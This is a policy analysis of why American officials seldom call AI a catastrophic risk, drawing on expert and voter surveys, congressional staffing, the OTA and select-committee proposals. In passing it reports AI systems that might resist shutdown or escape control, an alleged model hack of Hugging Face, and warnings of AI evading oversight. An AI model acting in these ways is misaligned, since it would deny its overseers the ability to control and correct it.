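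In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, described policymakers as inclined to dismiss such concerns as "overblown and speculative", and mostly approved. It based this on how far off advanced AI seemed. It cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Mythos model was finding thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, which made the second claim much harder to defend. An official who formed a view in 2025 and didn't revisit it could still be relying on evidence like the commentary's.

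Other officials had seen the newer evidence and were still unmoved. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defense conference that the extinction warnings were little more than fear of data centers and of change, put into well-crafted tweets. According to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), he thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could reduce the risks enough. Michael, an appointee rather than an elected official, had a reason to belittle warnings from Anthropic's staff, because the Pentagon was in a legal fight with the company at the time. A few days later President Donald Trump went further, telling reporters in Ireland that unnamed negative forces were to blame for the alarm and that what they warned of would not happen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展*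 (2026).

### Why AI experts disagree

Officials who call the danger speculative can point to a split among experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

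The central disagreement is about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. Someone who expects it to be a tool will find talk of AI resisting shutdown confused, however good the rest of the argument is.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. About 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals will seek some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may not explain the skepticism, because people who already worry are more likely to read about safety, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in that subject. The most worried were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

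Experts were less divided on whether the subject deserves attention. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120 percent, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. An expert who says the risk is overstated may therefore still think it is worth working on.

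In a separate 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. A senator could cite that number as proof that most experts expect things to go well or, like Beyer, consider the risk far too large to accept. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of catastrophe, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

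### Whether the warnings serve the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that humanity might lose control of AI and that companies should develop it more slowly. The news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that he asked for independent oversight of how companies build models, regulation of the whole industry and an international agreement, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

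Vice President JD Vance told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" and "a bit of a Trojan horse" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not say what he thought the companies hoped to gain. Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) describes him as wary of large companies using heavy regulation to shut out smaller ones. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) repeated the suspicion in December, quoting a column about the companies' pleas and adding that perhaps they just wanted to "cement their market position".

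An AI company could gain from warning about the risk in two ways. Warnings may lead to licences and compulsory audits, which may protect the leading firms because a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Warnings can also work as advertising, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds very capable, and investors may pay for a share of it. Neither requires anyone to lie, since executives might sincerely fear AI and still favor rules that suit their companies.

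There is little evidence that warnings of extinction are advertising for AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. But as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

They also note that many signers of the 2023 extinction statement, including academics and politicians, do not share the executives' financial interest. Some people who warn have given up money or position to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise it freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to disparage it and expected to lose his shares, though the company later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon had already left Anthropic when he gave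 his warning. None of them seems to have been helping an employer keep out competitors.

Another, weaker reply is that parts of the industry spend heavily to elect opponents of regulation, which they would hardly do if they secretly wanted it. Companies differ, and even one company could welcome light rules that burden its rivals while fighting strict ones that would slow its own work. Vance's suspicion is reasonable as a warning to read the details of any bill the companies support.

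A company can profit from saying something true, so its profit motive is not a reason to dismiss the danger itself. Vance didn't claim that it was, and he said in the same answer that there were "obviously risks to AI", although he also said that Americans "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

Distrust of the companies keeps politicians quiet mainly when they think the companies are the only people giving the warning. Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders are both critics of big technology firms, and both were early to warn about AI's dangers. In September 2026 Hawley demanded details from OpenAI about an incident in which one of its models allegedly hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Korea Daily reported. He saw the companies' untrustworthiness as part of the danger.

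Officials who distrust AI companies' warnings might listen to someone with no commercial interest in AI. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a House of Lords debate in January 2026 by calling the control of advanced AI "the most pressing issue facing humanity". In his question to ministers, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, rather than a company, on future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

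### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", its editors wrote, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how to assess such risks. A House of Lords committee took a similar but milder view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee accepted that it could not rule out catastrophe, but judged apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

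This argument is most persuasive when applied to a legislature. A committee has limited hearing days, and a day spent on superintelligence is not spent on biased hiring software or faked pornography. Someone who finds the catastrophe plausible could still decide that Congress should first help the people AI is already hurting.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the premises of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to the argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while asking to regulate themselves, keeps public discussion on future dangers, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. They objected that a trend may accompany the talk but have another cause. Even if the talk has a real effect, it need not take anything away from present problems, since extra money for AI could pay for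 work on both present and future ones.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which were all about AI's existential threat, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

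In the first and third experiments, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not clearly change in the third, whereas they should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity.

One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence that warnings about existential threats distract people from immediate harms. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to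 cause immediate harms than existential ones.

Unlike members of the public, though, committees have to ration hearing days, so *Nature*'s editors could accept the study's numbers in full and still worry about what committees do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, raises the same reservation about agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The record in Congress so far offers little support for this worry. Even at the height of the alarm about extinction, the AI measure closest to passing dealt with electricity costs.

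An official who accepted the distraction argument would speak often about present harms and rarely about extinction. Many Democrats did this in the first half of 2026, when far more of them criticised AI than described it as a catastrophic risk. But officials who cared only about their voters' most immediate complaints would have done the same.

### What officials have told researchers

Surveys of officials go back several years, but most asked about other risks. Of the US county, city and township officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, 83 percent expected AI to bring more surveillance by 2050, and 69 percent expected it to bring more misinformation.

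State legislators were worried even earlier. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports a survey of 129 legislative offices in 44 states from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In it, 73 percent chose a statement calling AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" over one saying the risks would not be too difficult to address. About 65 percent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on that. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, and they were probably those with some interest in AI. Someone worried only about privacy could also have endorsed the statement about "social and ethical risks."

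In the same survey, Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to on AI. On social and ethical questions, however, both parties ranked academic researchers second out of seven groups on average. If that still holds, professors would probably be safer messengers than chief executives.

The most recent survey, which comes closest to the question, was run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, helped pay for it. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the think tank questioned 111 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the executive and legislative branches (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). *Safety Takes a Back Seat*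 (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050.

Those numbers are high for people who judge threats for a living, and they make it hard to call the worry fringe. Still, two thirds did not say they expected a permanent loss of control within the decade, and most put the chance of a catastrophe below 5 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation had not led to broad public calls for it. This suggests hidden concern, though some respondents were serving in government, where speaking out on policy may not be part of the job. Nobody seems to have asked members of Congress the same questions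 in confidence.

### Whether hearing the argument changes minds

If officials doubt the danger because they have never heard the case for it, a good explanation should persuade some of them. Researchers tested such an explanation on an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why superhuman AI could cause extinction, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with a moderator who raised objections, and took questions. Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

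*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports results for the 89 people who answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, but this overstates the shift because people chose from broad ranges. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Most legislators probably resemble the newcomers more than the experts, which is encouraging for anyone who briefs them.

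But these people had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they arrived with estimates ten times those of the median AI researcher in 2023. The study had no comparison group, nobody checked whether the change lasted, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. It is weak evidence of how a skeptical committee chair would react.

The Harvard results also complicate Field's finding that people who know less about the subject worry less. Before the talk, attendees who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as those who didn't. Afterwards, the newcomers had raised their estimates and were more worried than the better informed. Perhaps the argument seems stronger when people first hear it than it will once they have spent time with the objections.

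The British signatures don't settle the matter either. By lgonza's figures, about half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed signed on. They may have come to believe in the danger, or they may have signed a cautious statement out of courtesy.

### Telling disbelief from fear

A member who thinks the warnings are nonsense may have the same public record as one who is frightened by them but fears ridicule. Only the frightened member should express more worry in a confidential survey than in public. The committee leader who anonymously called Coxon wrong looks like a real disbeliever, since anonymity would have made it easy to admit concern.

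Officials who stay silent out of fear and officials who sincerely doubt the risk should also respond to different events. A fearful official can speak once enough colleagues do, even if nothing new has been learned about AI. A sincere skeptic needs new evidence, and one who distrusts the AI companies needs it from someone else. Officials could largely test which group they belong to by asking themselves what evidence would change their minds. Someone who can name a result, such as an independent laboratory showing a model resisting shutdown, is probably a skeptic in good faith.

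Real cases are rarely clear-cut. A former British defence secretary wrote in a commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, about long believing that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity and now seeing superintelligent AI as a threat of similar scale. This seems to be a sincere change of mind, prompted partly by the warnings of leading AI scientists. But the former minister was retiring from the House of Lords at the time and had less to lose by speaking out.

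## Too little technical expertise on legislators' staffs

A member of Congress who wonders whether the warnings about AI are right will probably ask an aide, who may know little more than the member does. A lack of expert staff could partly explain why few officials describe AI as a catastrophic risk if those who understand frontier AI tend to worry more about it, and if the others don't understand it because they lack knowledgeable staff. In that case, hiring experts could be enough to make more members describe AI this way.

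### Who advises a member

In a study of technical advice to Congress, the R Street Institute (2018), a Washington think tank, pointed out that members have to rely on their staff and on agencies such as the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers their questions. It quoted Sen. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, who once said of senators' technical knowledge that "most of us are Gilligan," the bumbling castaway of a 1960s television comedy, and that "there aren't a whole lot of professors."

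Congress needs more expertise of its own than the British parliament. In a parliamentary system, civil servants develop much of the policy, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself, as the scholar Kevin Kosar explains in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Few people in a congressional office work on policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) covers 16 job titles, only four of which are legislative. The other staff run the office, handle the press or help constituents. A legislative assistant usually covers several subjects, so one person may have to divide the week among AI, health care and farming.

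The median legislative assistant in the House earned about $80,000 in 2025, and a machine learning engineer could earn several times that at an AI company, though pay for legislative assistants has risen almost 18 percent since 2016 after inflation. The pay records don't include education, and nobody seems to publish how many aides have technical training or how many subjects each one handles.

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2021* (Petersen, 2021) reports that the House employed 9,034 staff in 2021, barely more than in 1977 and 14 percent fewer than in 2009. From 1977 to 2021, staff also shifted from committees to members' personal offices. That probably left the House with somewhat less specialized knowledge, because a committee aide can spend years on one subject, while a personal-office aide has to work on whatever the member needs that week.

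Many aides also leave before they learn much. LegiStorm's *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst* ranked House staff turnover in 2022 as the second worst since at least 2001. In *Testimony of Omar Awan* (March 2026), Awan, who spent 22 years in the House's administrative office, told appropriators that high turnover and lost institutional knowledge remained problems. He added that the House has no shared benchmark for what a sustainable office looks like, so each office sets its own staffing and pay each year.

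Senators have tried to learn about AI without relying on aides. In 2023 Chuck Schumer arranged three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums, but many of the advances they heard about are now obsolete, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Briefings go out of date unless someone stays to update them. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told Raw Story in 2026 that the Senate had yet to develop real depth on what it should do about AI.

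### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. At its height, OTA published around 50 reports a year, on subjects such as climate change and whether Ronald Reagan's missile defense plan could work, according to the American Physical Society. The Congressional Research Service gave members quick answers. *The OTA Legacy*, published by OTA, describes the office's analysis as deeper and more technical.

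OTA was small, with a staff of about 150 according to the physicists' society and around 200 according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment*. Both give a final budget of $22 million. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut off its funding as part of a promise to shrink the legislature's workforce. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that many of its duties "could probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service." OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly take an appropriation.

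The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, about as many reports as OTA published in four months at its peak, although OTA's output included shorter papers. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020).

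Members have tried to bring back OTA in nearly every Congress since 2001. The House approved $6 million for it in a 2019 spending bill, but the Senate removed the money, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. A bill to revive and rename the office had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican, in the Congress that began in 2019. The next version had 31 and the one after that 11, according to a 2026 article by the same group, which campaigns for OTA's return. Support fell as AI was becoming a major subject in Washington. GAO's new office may have made the case seem less urgent, but these numbers aren't evidence that many members felt they badly needed technical advice.

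Bill Foster and Don Beyer, two of the members most concerned about AI, are among the bill's main backers. When they and their allies reintroduced it in 2022, Beyer named AI among the complex issues facing Congress, according to *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act* (Falls Church News-Press, 2022). The demand for experts seems to come largely from members who already know the subject.

More recently, in July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published two draft bills. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's science and technology office permanent, and its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The commission published the first with an invitation to any member interested in sponsoring it. A year earlier, House appropriators had voted to cut GAO's funding by 49 percent, the Center for Study of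 Responsive Law reported. A committee vote is only one step toward a cut, but it shows that Congress could lose expertise it already has.

### Fellows paid by outsiders

Fellowships can put a technologist in an office within months. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, both non-profits, recruit people with technical or policy skills and pay them to work for a member or committee, typically for about a year. An office with a tight budget gets free help from someone it could rarely afford to hire.

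In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophe and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in Congress through Horizon. Critics complained that this network was steering lawmakers toward distant dangers and away from present harms.

That complaint doesn't show that any fellow gave bad advice, and offices choose whether to host a fellow. But fellowships are a poor test of whether technical knowledge leads to concern, because a program may attract people who already fear AI. An office that hosts one of them may become more worried because of the fellow's existing views rather than their technical training. Congress could remove the suspicion by paying for technologists itself.

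### Members who know the technology

Members with technical backgrounds offer a more direct test. Foster is a physicist who first programmed neural networks at a national laboratory in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Beyer has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. Roe concluded in *What Washington Says About AGI* that "those who know the technology fear it." Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally." Beyer has complained about people in the industry who say a dangerous system could simply be unplugged, and said he did not want reassurance from anyone who didn't take the risk seriously.

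Roe found these three by looking among members who were already worried, so these examples don't show how many technically trained members are not worried. All three are also Democrats. Beyer enrolled in his degree while in Congress, so his interest in AI may have led to his expertise. Bernie Sanders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley reached the same concern without a technical background, so that background isn't necessary for it.

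Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is hard to fit into this explanation. He has a graduate degree in AI and more formal training in the subject than almost anyone else in Congress, and he used it to talk colleagues out of one version of the fear of AI. In 2023 he told The New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to them that the main dangers of AI would not come from evil robots. Roe's list of members who take AGI seriously, published in January 2026, does not include him.

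He still takes an interest in regulation. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft national framework for AI. Lieu, who said in July that he was "still freaked out by AI", praised them for it, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). But he objected to the draft's three-year override of state laws on developing AI models, saying that nobody knows what AI will look like by then. So two members who understand the technology can still disagree about how much uncertainty a law should allow for.

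Obernolte's view would be less surprising among AI researchers, who disagreed in Field's survey about whether advanced AI will be a controllable tool. Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't settle the question. An aide who had studied the arguments about loss of control might be more worried than one who had only built software, though an aide who chose to study them was probably already worried.

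### What briefings do to legislators

The evidence from Foster and Obernolte is about people who spent years on a subject, but most members will get half an hour with an aide. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested the effect of a short briefing in an experiment inside a state legislature, reported in *Legislating while Learning* (2018). Unlike ControlAI's campaign in Britain, the experiment had a proper comparison group.

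Zelizer worked as an intern for the legislature's veterans caucus and selected 76 members of the lower house and 16 bills about veterans. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and he briefed each one in private on four of the bills, chosen at random. He explained the problem each bill addressed, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, and told them the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. He then looked at whether they publicly backed a bill by cosponsoring it.

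Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills on which they had been briefed and 8.1 percent of those on which they had not. That is an increase of more than 60 percent from a low base, but with the margin of error, the increase could be anywhere from about one percentage point to nearly ten. The difference suggests that some legislators stay silent because they don't know enough about a proposal to support it.

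The briefings mainly helped legislators act on views they already held. Zelizer estimated how inclined each legislator was to support a bill from how often they had backed its sponsor's other bills. The briefing made almost no difference among legislators who had rarely backed the sponsor. Among those with an average record of support, it raised cosponsorship from about 5 to 11 percent, and the effect was larger among closer allies. If AI briefings work the same way, they would give worried members the confidence to speak but persuade few skeptics.

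Information could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about it were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than those who hadn't. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out after the fact, but one would hope expert staff would have this effect.

Members of Congress have more staff than these legislators did, and superintelligence is far more contested than scholarships for military cadets. Zelizer also had little competition for legislators' attention, because no lobbyist in that state represented veterans' groups, whereas lobbyists and donors are eager to supply information on AI. *Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four further experiments in two states, suggests that a staffer could still compete with them. It found that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate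 public advocate or professional lobbyists did.

In a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent state legislators briefs on matters such as mask wearing. Legislators who received the briefs wrote 24 percent more social media posts using the language of COVID research than a control group did, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Those with more staff also tended to write more of these posts. Expertise can evidently change officials' public language, at least during a widely recognized emergency.

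### The select committee proposal

Congress could also concentrate its expertise in one place. In September 2026, Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders to set up a select committee on AI. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a panel with bipartisan leadership and the power to subpoena witnesses, which would recommend legislation. Gallego argued that Congress does not need to settle experts' disagreements about timelines and probabilities before responding.

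Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a similar committee later that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Solender reported that Lieu had privately pitched the idea to House Democratic leaders, but that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had not yet decided whether to pursue it.

After Democrats won both chambers in November, the proposal became part of the contest to lead the party in the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to suggest a select committee with enough power and resources to keep pace with the technology. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, to stop the systems from "advancing beyond our ability to control them." Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint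 committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

The existing committees have jurisdiction to protect. The Senate Commerce Committee handles science and technology policy and oversees agencies including NIST, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), and the House has its own science committee. Some members privately objected that a new panel would clash with the current ones, although most of Solender's sources said the idea had wide support. Gallego's version would make recommendations, so the older committees would presumably still handle the bills. Van Hollen's plan seems meant to reassure those committees' chairs.

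The senior House Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong also backed a select committee, saying "it would be a waste" to have their own staff learn a great deal about AI when such a panel could "do that work for me."

That division of labor is sensible, and the same reasoning justified OTA, but it would let a few people shape what hundreds of others believe. In Zelizer's experiments, legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed also became more supportive, and the effect was nearly 80 percent as large as briefing them directly. A select committee led by members like Foster would therefore spread a different message from one led by members like Obernolte, even if both hired the same experts.

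Zelizer also found some evidence that legislators become less willing to take positions when they lose a specialist committee. After the state legislature he studied abolished its joint committee on veterans, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. There was no comparable fall for bills on other subjects, which had no obvious connection to the committee. This pattern is suggestive, though something else may have contributed.

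### How quickly expertise could grow

The Senate could start a select committee early in 2027 if the new majority wants one, because it wouldn't need the House's agreement, as it would for a joint committee. Fellows could arrive within the year. A revived OTA would take longer, because it would have to recruit an entire staff, and Congress took about a year to fund the original after creating it. Staff turnover in members' offices will probably be the slowest to improve, because it depends on pay and workload in each of hundreds of offices.

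More technical expertise on staff would probably lead members to describe AI as a catastrophic risk somewhat more often, mostly those who are already uneasy and don't trust their own grasp of the subject. But the shortage of expert staff cannot have been the main reason members were quiet, because they could call for urgent action without an expert in the office. Far more of them were warning about AI in November 2026 than in January, though their offices had much the same aides.

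Lawmakers had more trouble saying what action to take. In the week of Coxon's warning, Solender described them as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage, with proposals ranging from a compulsory off switch to a ban on superintelligence. A technically trained aide could tell a member whether an off switch would work on a system that had copied itself elsewhere, or how a ban would define superintelligence. Some answers would worry the member more, and others would persuade the member to drop a bill.

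## Voters who agree but rarely vote on the issue

A member of Congress who believes the warnings about AI and knows what to propose still has to win the next election. Most voters are uneasy about AI, but few seem to choose a candidate over it, so officials may talk instead about issues that win votes. This explanation requires that AI has low salience, meaning that it weighs little in people's votes, and that members mostly talk about high-salience issues.

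Headlines about polls often confuse agreement, worry and salience. Pollsters ask some people whether they agree with a proposal, such as slowing AI down, or how worried they are. Neither answer shows salience, meaning how much the issue affects their vote. A voter can want AI slowed and fear that it will end humanity, but still choose candidates based entirely on gas prices.

### What voters want and fear

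AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

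In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if those standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a computer scientist at the university who said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

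Politico asked more than 2,000 adults that month to imagine that they were developing AI and began to see signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-two percent said they would stop and hope other labs did the same, and 38 percent said they would carry on. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, concluded that an anti-AI candidate for president would crush a pro-AI one. That doesn't follow, because the question asked what people would do as developers who had already seen signs of danger, and did not mention candidates or government. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that when people considered AI development without that premise, they wanted to slow it but not stop it.

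Opposition to superintelligence itself is also fairly common. In late September the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In December, Transformer ran a poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". But a president who didn't back one might lose very few voters over it.

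Most of these polls came soon after the September warnings, so they may have measured worry near a peak. A longer comparison suggests that worry had been growing for years among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

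Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they worry about AI than in their support for some of the remedies. In a poll on 18–21 September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet Labow found similar support in both parties for making human control a priority. A Republican member can therefore promise to keep humans in charge and have most Republican voters agree, but one who warns of extinction will be speaking to voters who are less worried than a Democrat's.

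### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

In June 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues from a list. One percent put AI first and another 3 percent put it second, while 46 percent put cost of living first or second (Echelon Insights, *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline*, 2026).

AI did no better when voters had to supply their own answer. In a survey of 3,554 adults on 6–12 July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters which one issue they most wanted their district's congressional candidates to talk about. Twenty-nine percent of registered voters gave an economic answer, and AI was not among the subjects that reached 4 percent. Butler (2026) describes the survey in *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*.

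In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues respondents said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. The group has no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant, so the ranking is more believable than one from an AI company would be.

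AI looks far more important in polls that let people choose several issues. When AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. But 85 percent counted the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the Iran war, EconoTimes reported. These figures total 337 percent, so people named more than three issues on average. People can name AI in such a poll without ranking it against the other issues, but choosing between two candidates often requires them to.

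Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson said in an article carried by techyes (2026) that more than 60 percent of each party's voters wanted AI regulated and slowed, but that AI and data centers were not rising to the top of voters' priorities, "at least not yet". He thought AI was competing for limited attention in a very busy period.

Voters also don't trust either party much more than the other on AI. Labow found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. By contrast, the health research organization KFF found in September that 42 percent of registered voters trusted Democrats on health care costs and 22 percent trusted Republicans. A Democrat with one minute of airtime would usually do better to talk about health care. The 39 percent who trust neither party on AI could be an opening for a candidate who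 wants to be known for the issue, but winning them over would take time and money.

### A district where most voters want AI slowed

A majority of voters can agree with a legislator and still give her little reason to speak, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a legislator expects to win her district by 52,000 votes to 48,000, and 60 percent of each candidate's voters want AI slowed. If she calls for a slowdown, she can win over some of her opponent's 28,800 voters who want one, but she can also lose some of her own 20,800 voters who don't. Each voter who switches candidates changes her lead by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

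| Slowdown supporters who switch to her | Slowdown opponents who leave her | Voters gained | Voters lost | Change in her lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 288 | 208 | +160 |
| 1% | 2% | 288 | 416 | −256 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,440 | 416 | +2,048 |

In the top row she gains 160 votes on a lead of 4,000, hardly enough to justify campaigning on the issue. In the second row she loses votes even though 60 percent of the district agrees with her, because the minority cares more. This happens once opponents are about 1.4 times as likely to switch as supporters. Speaking out gives her a clear gain only in the bottom row, where one slowdown supporter in twenty would change sides. Even then, hostile advertising that turned another 1,000 of her voters against her would erase almost all of that gain.

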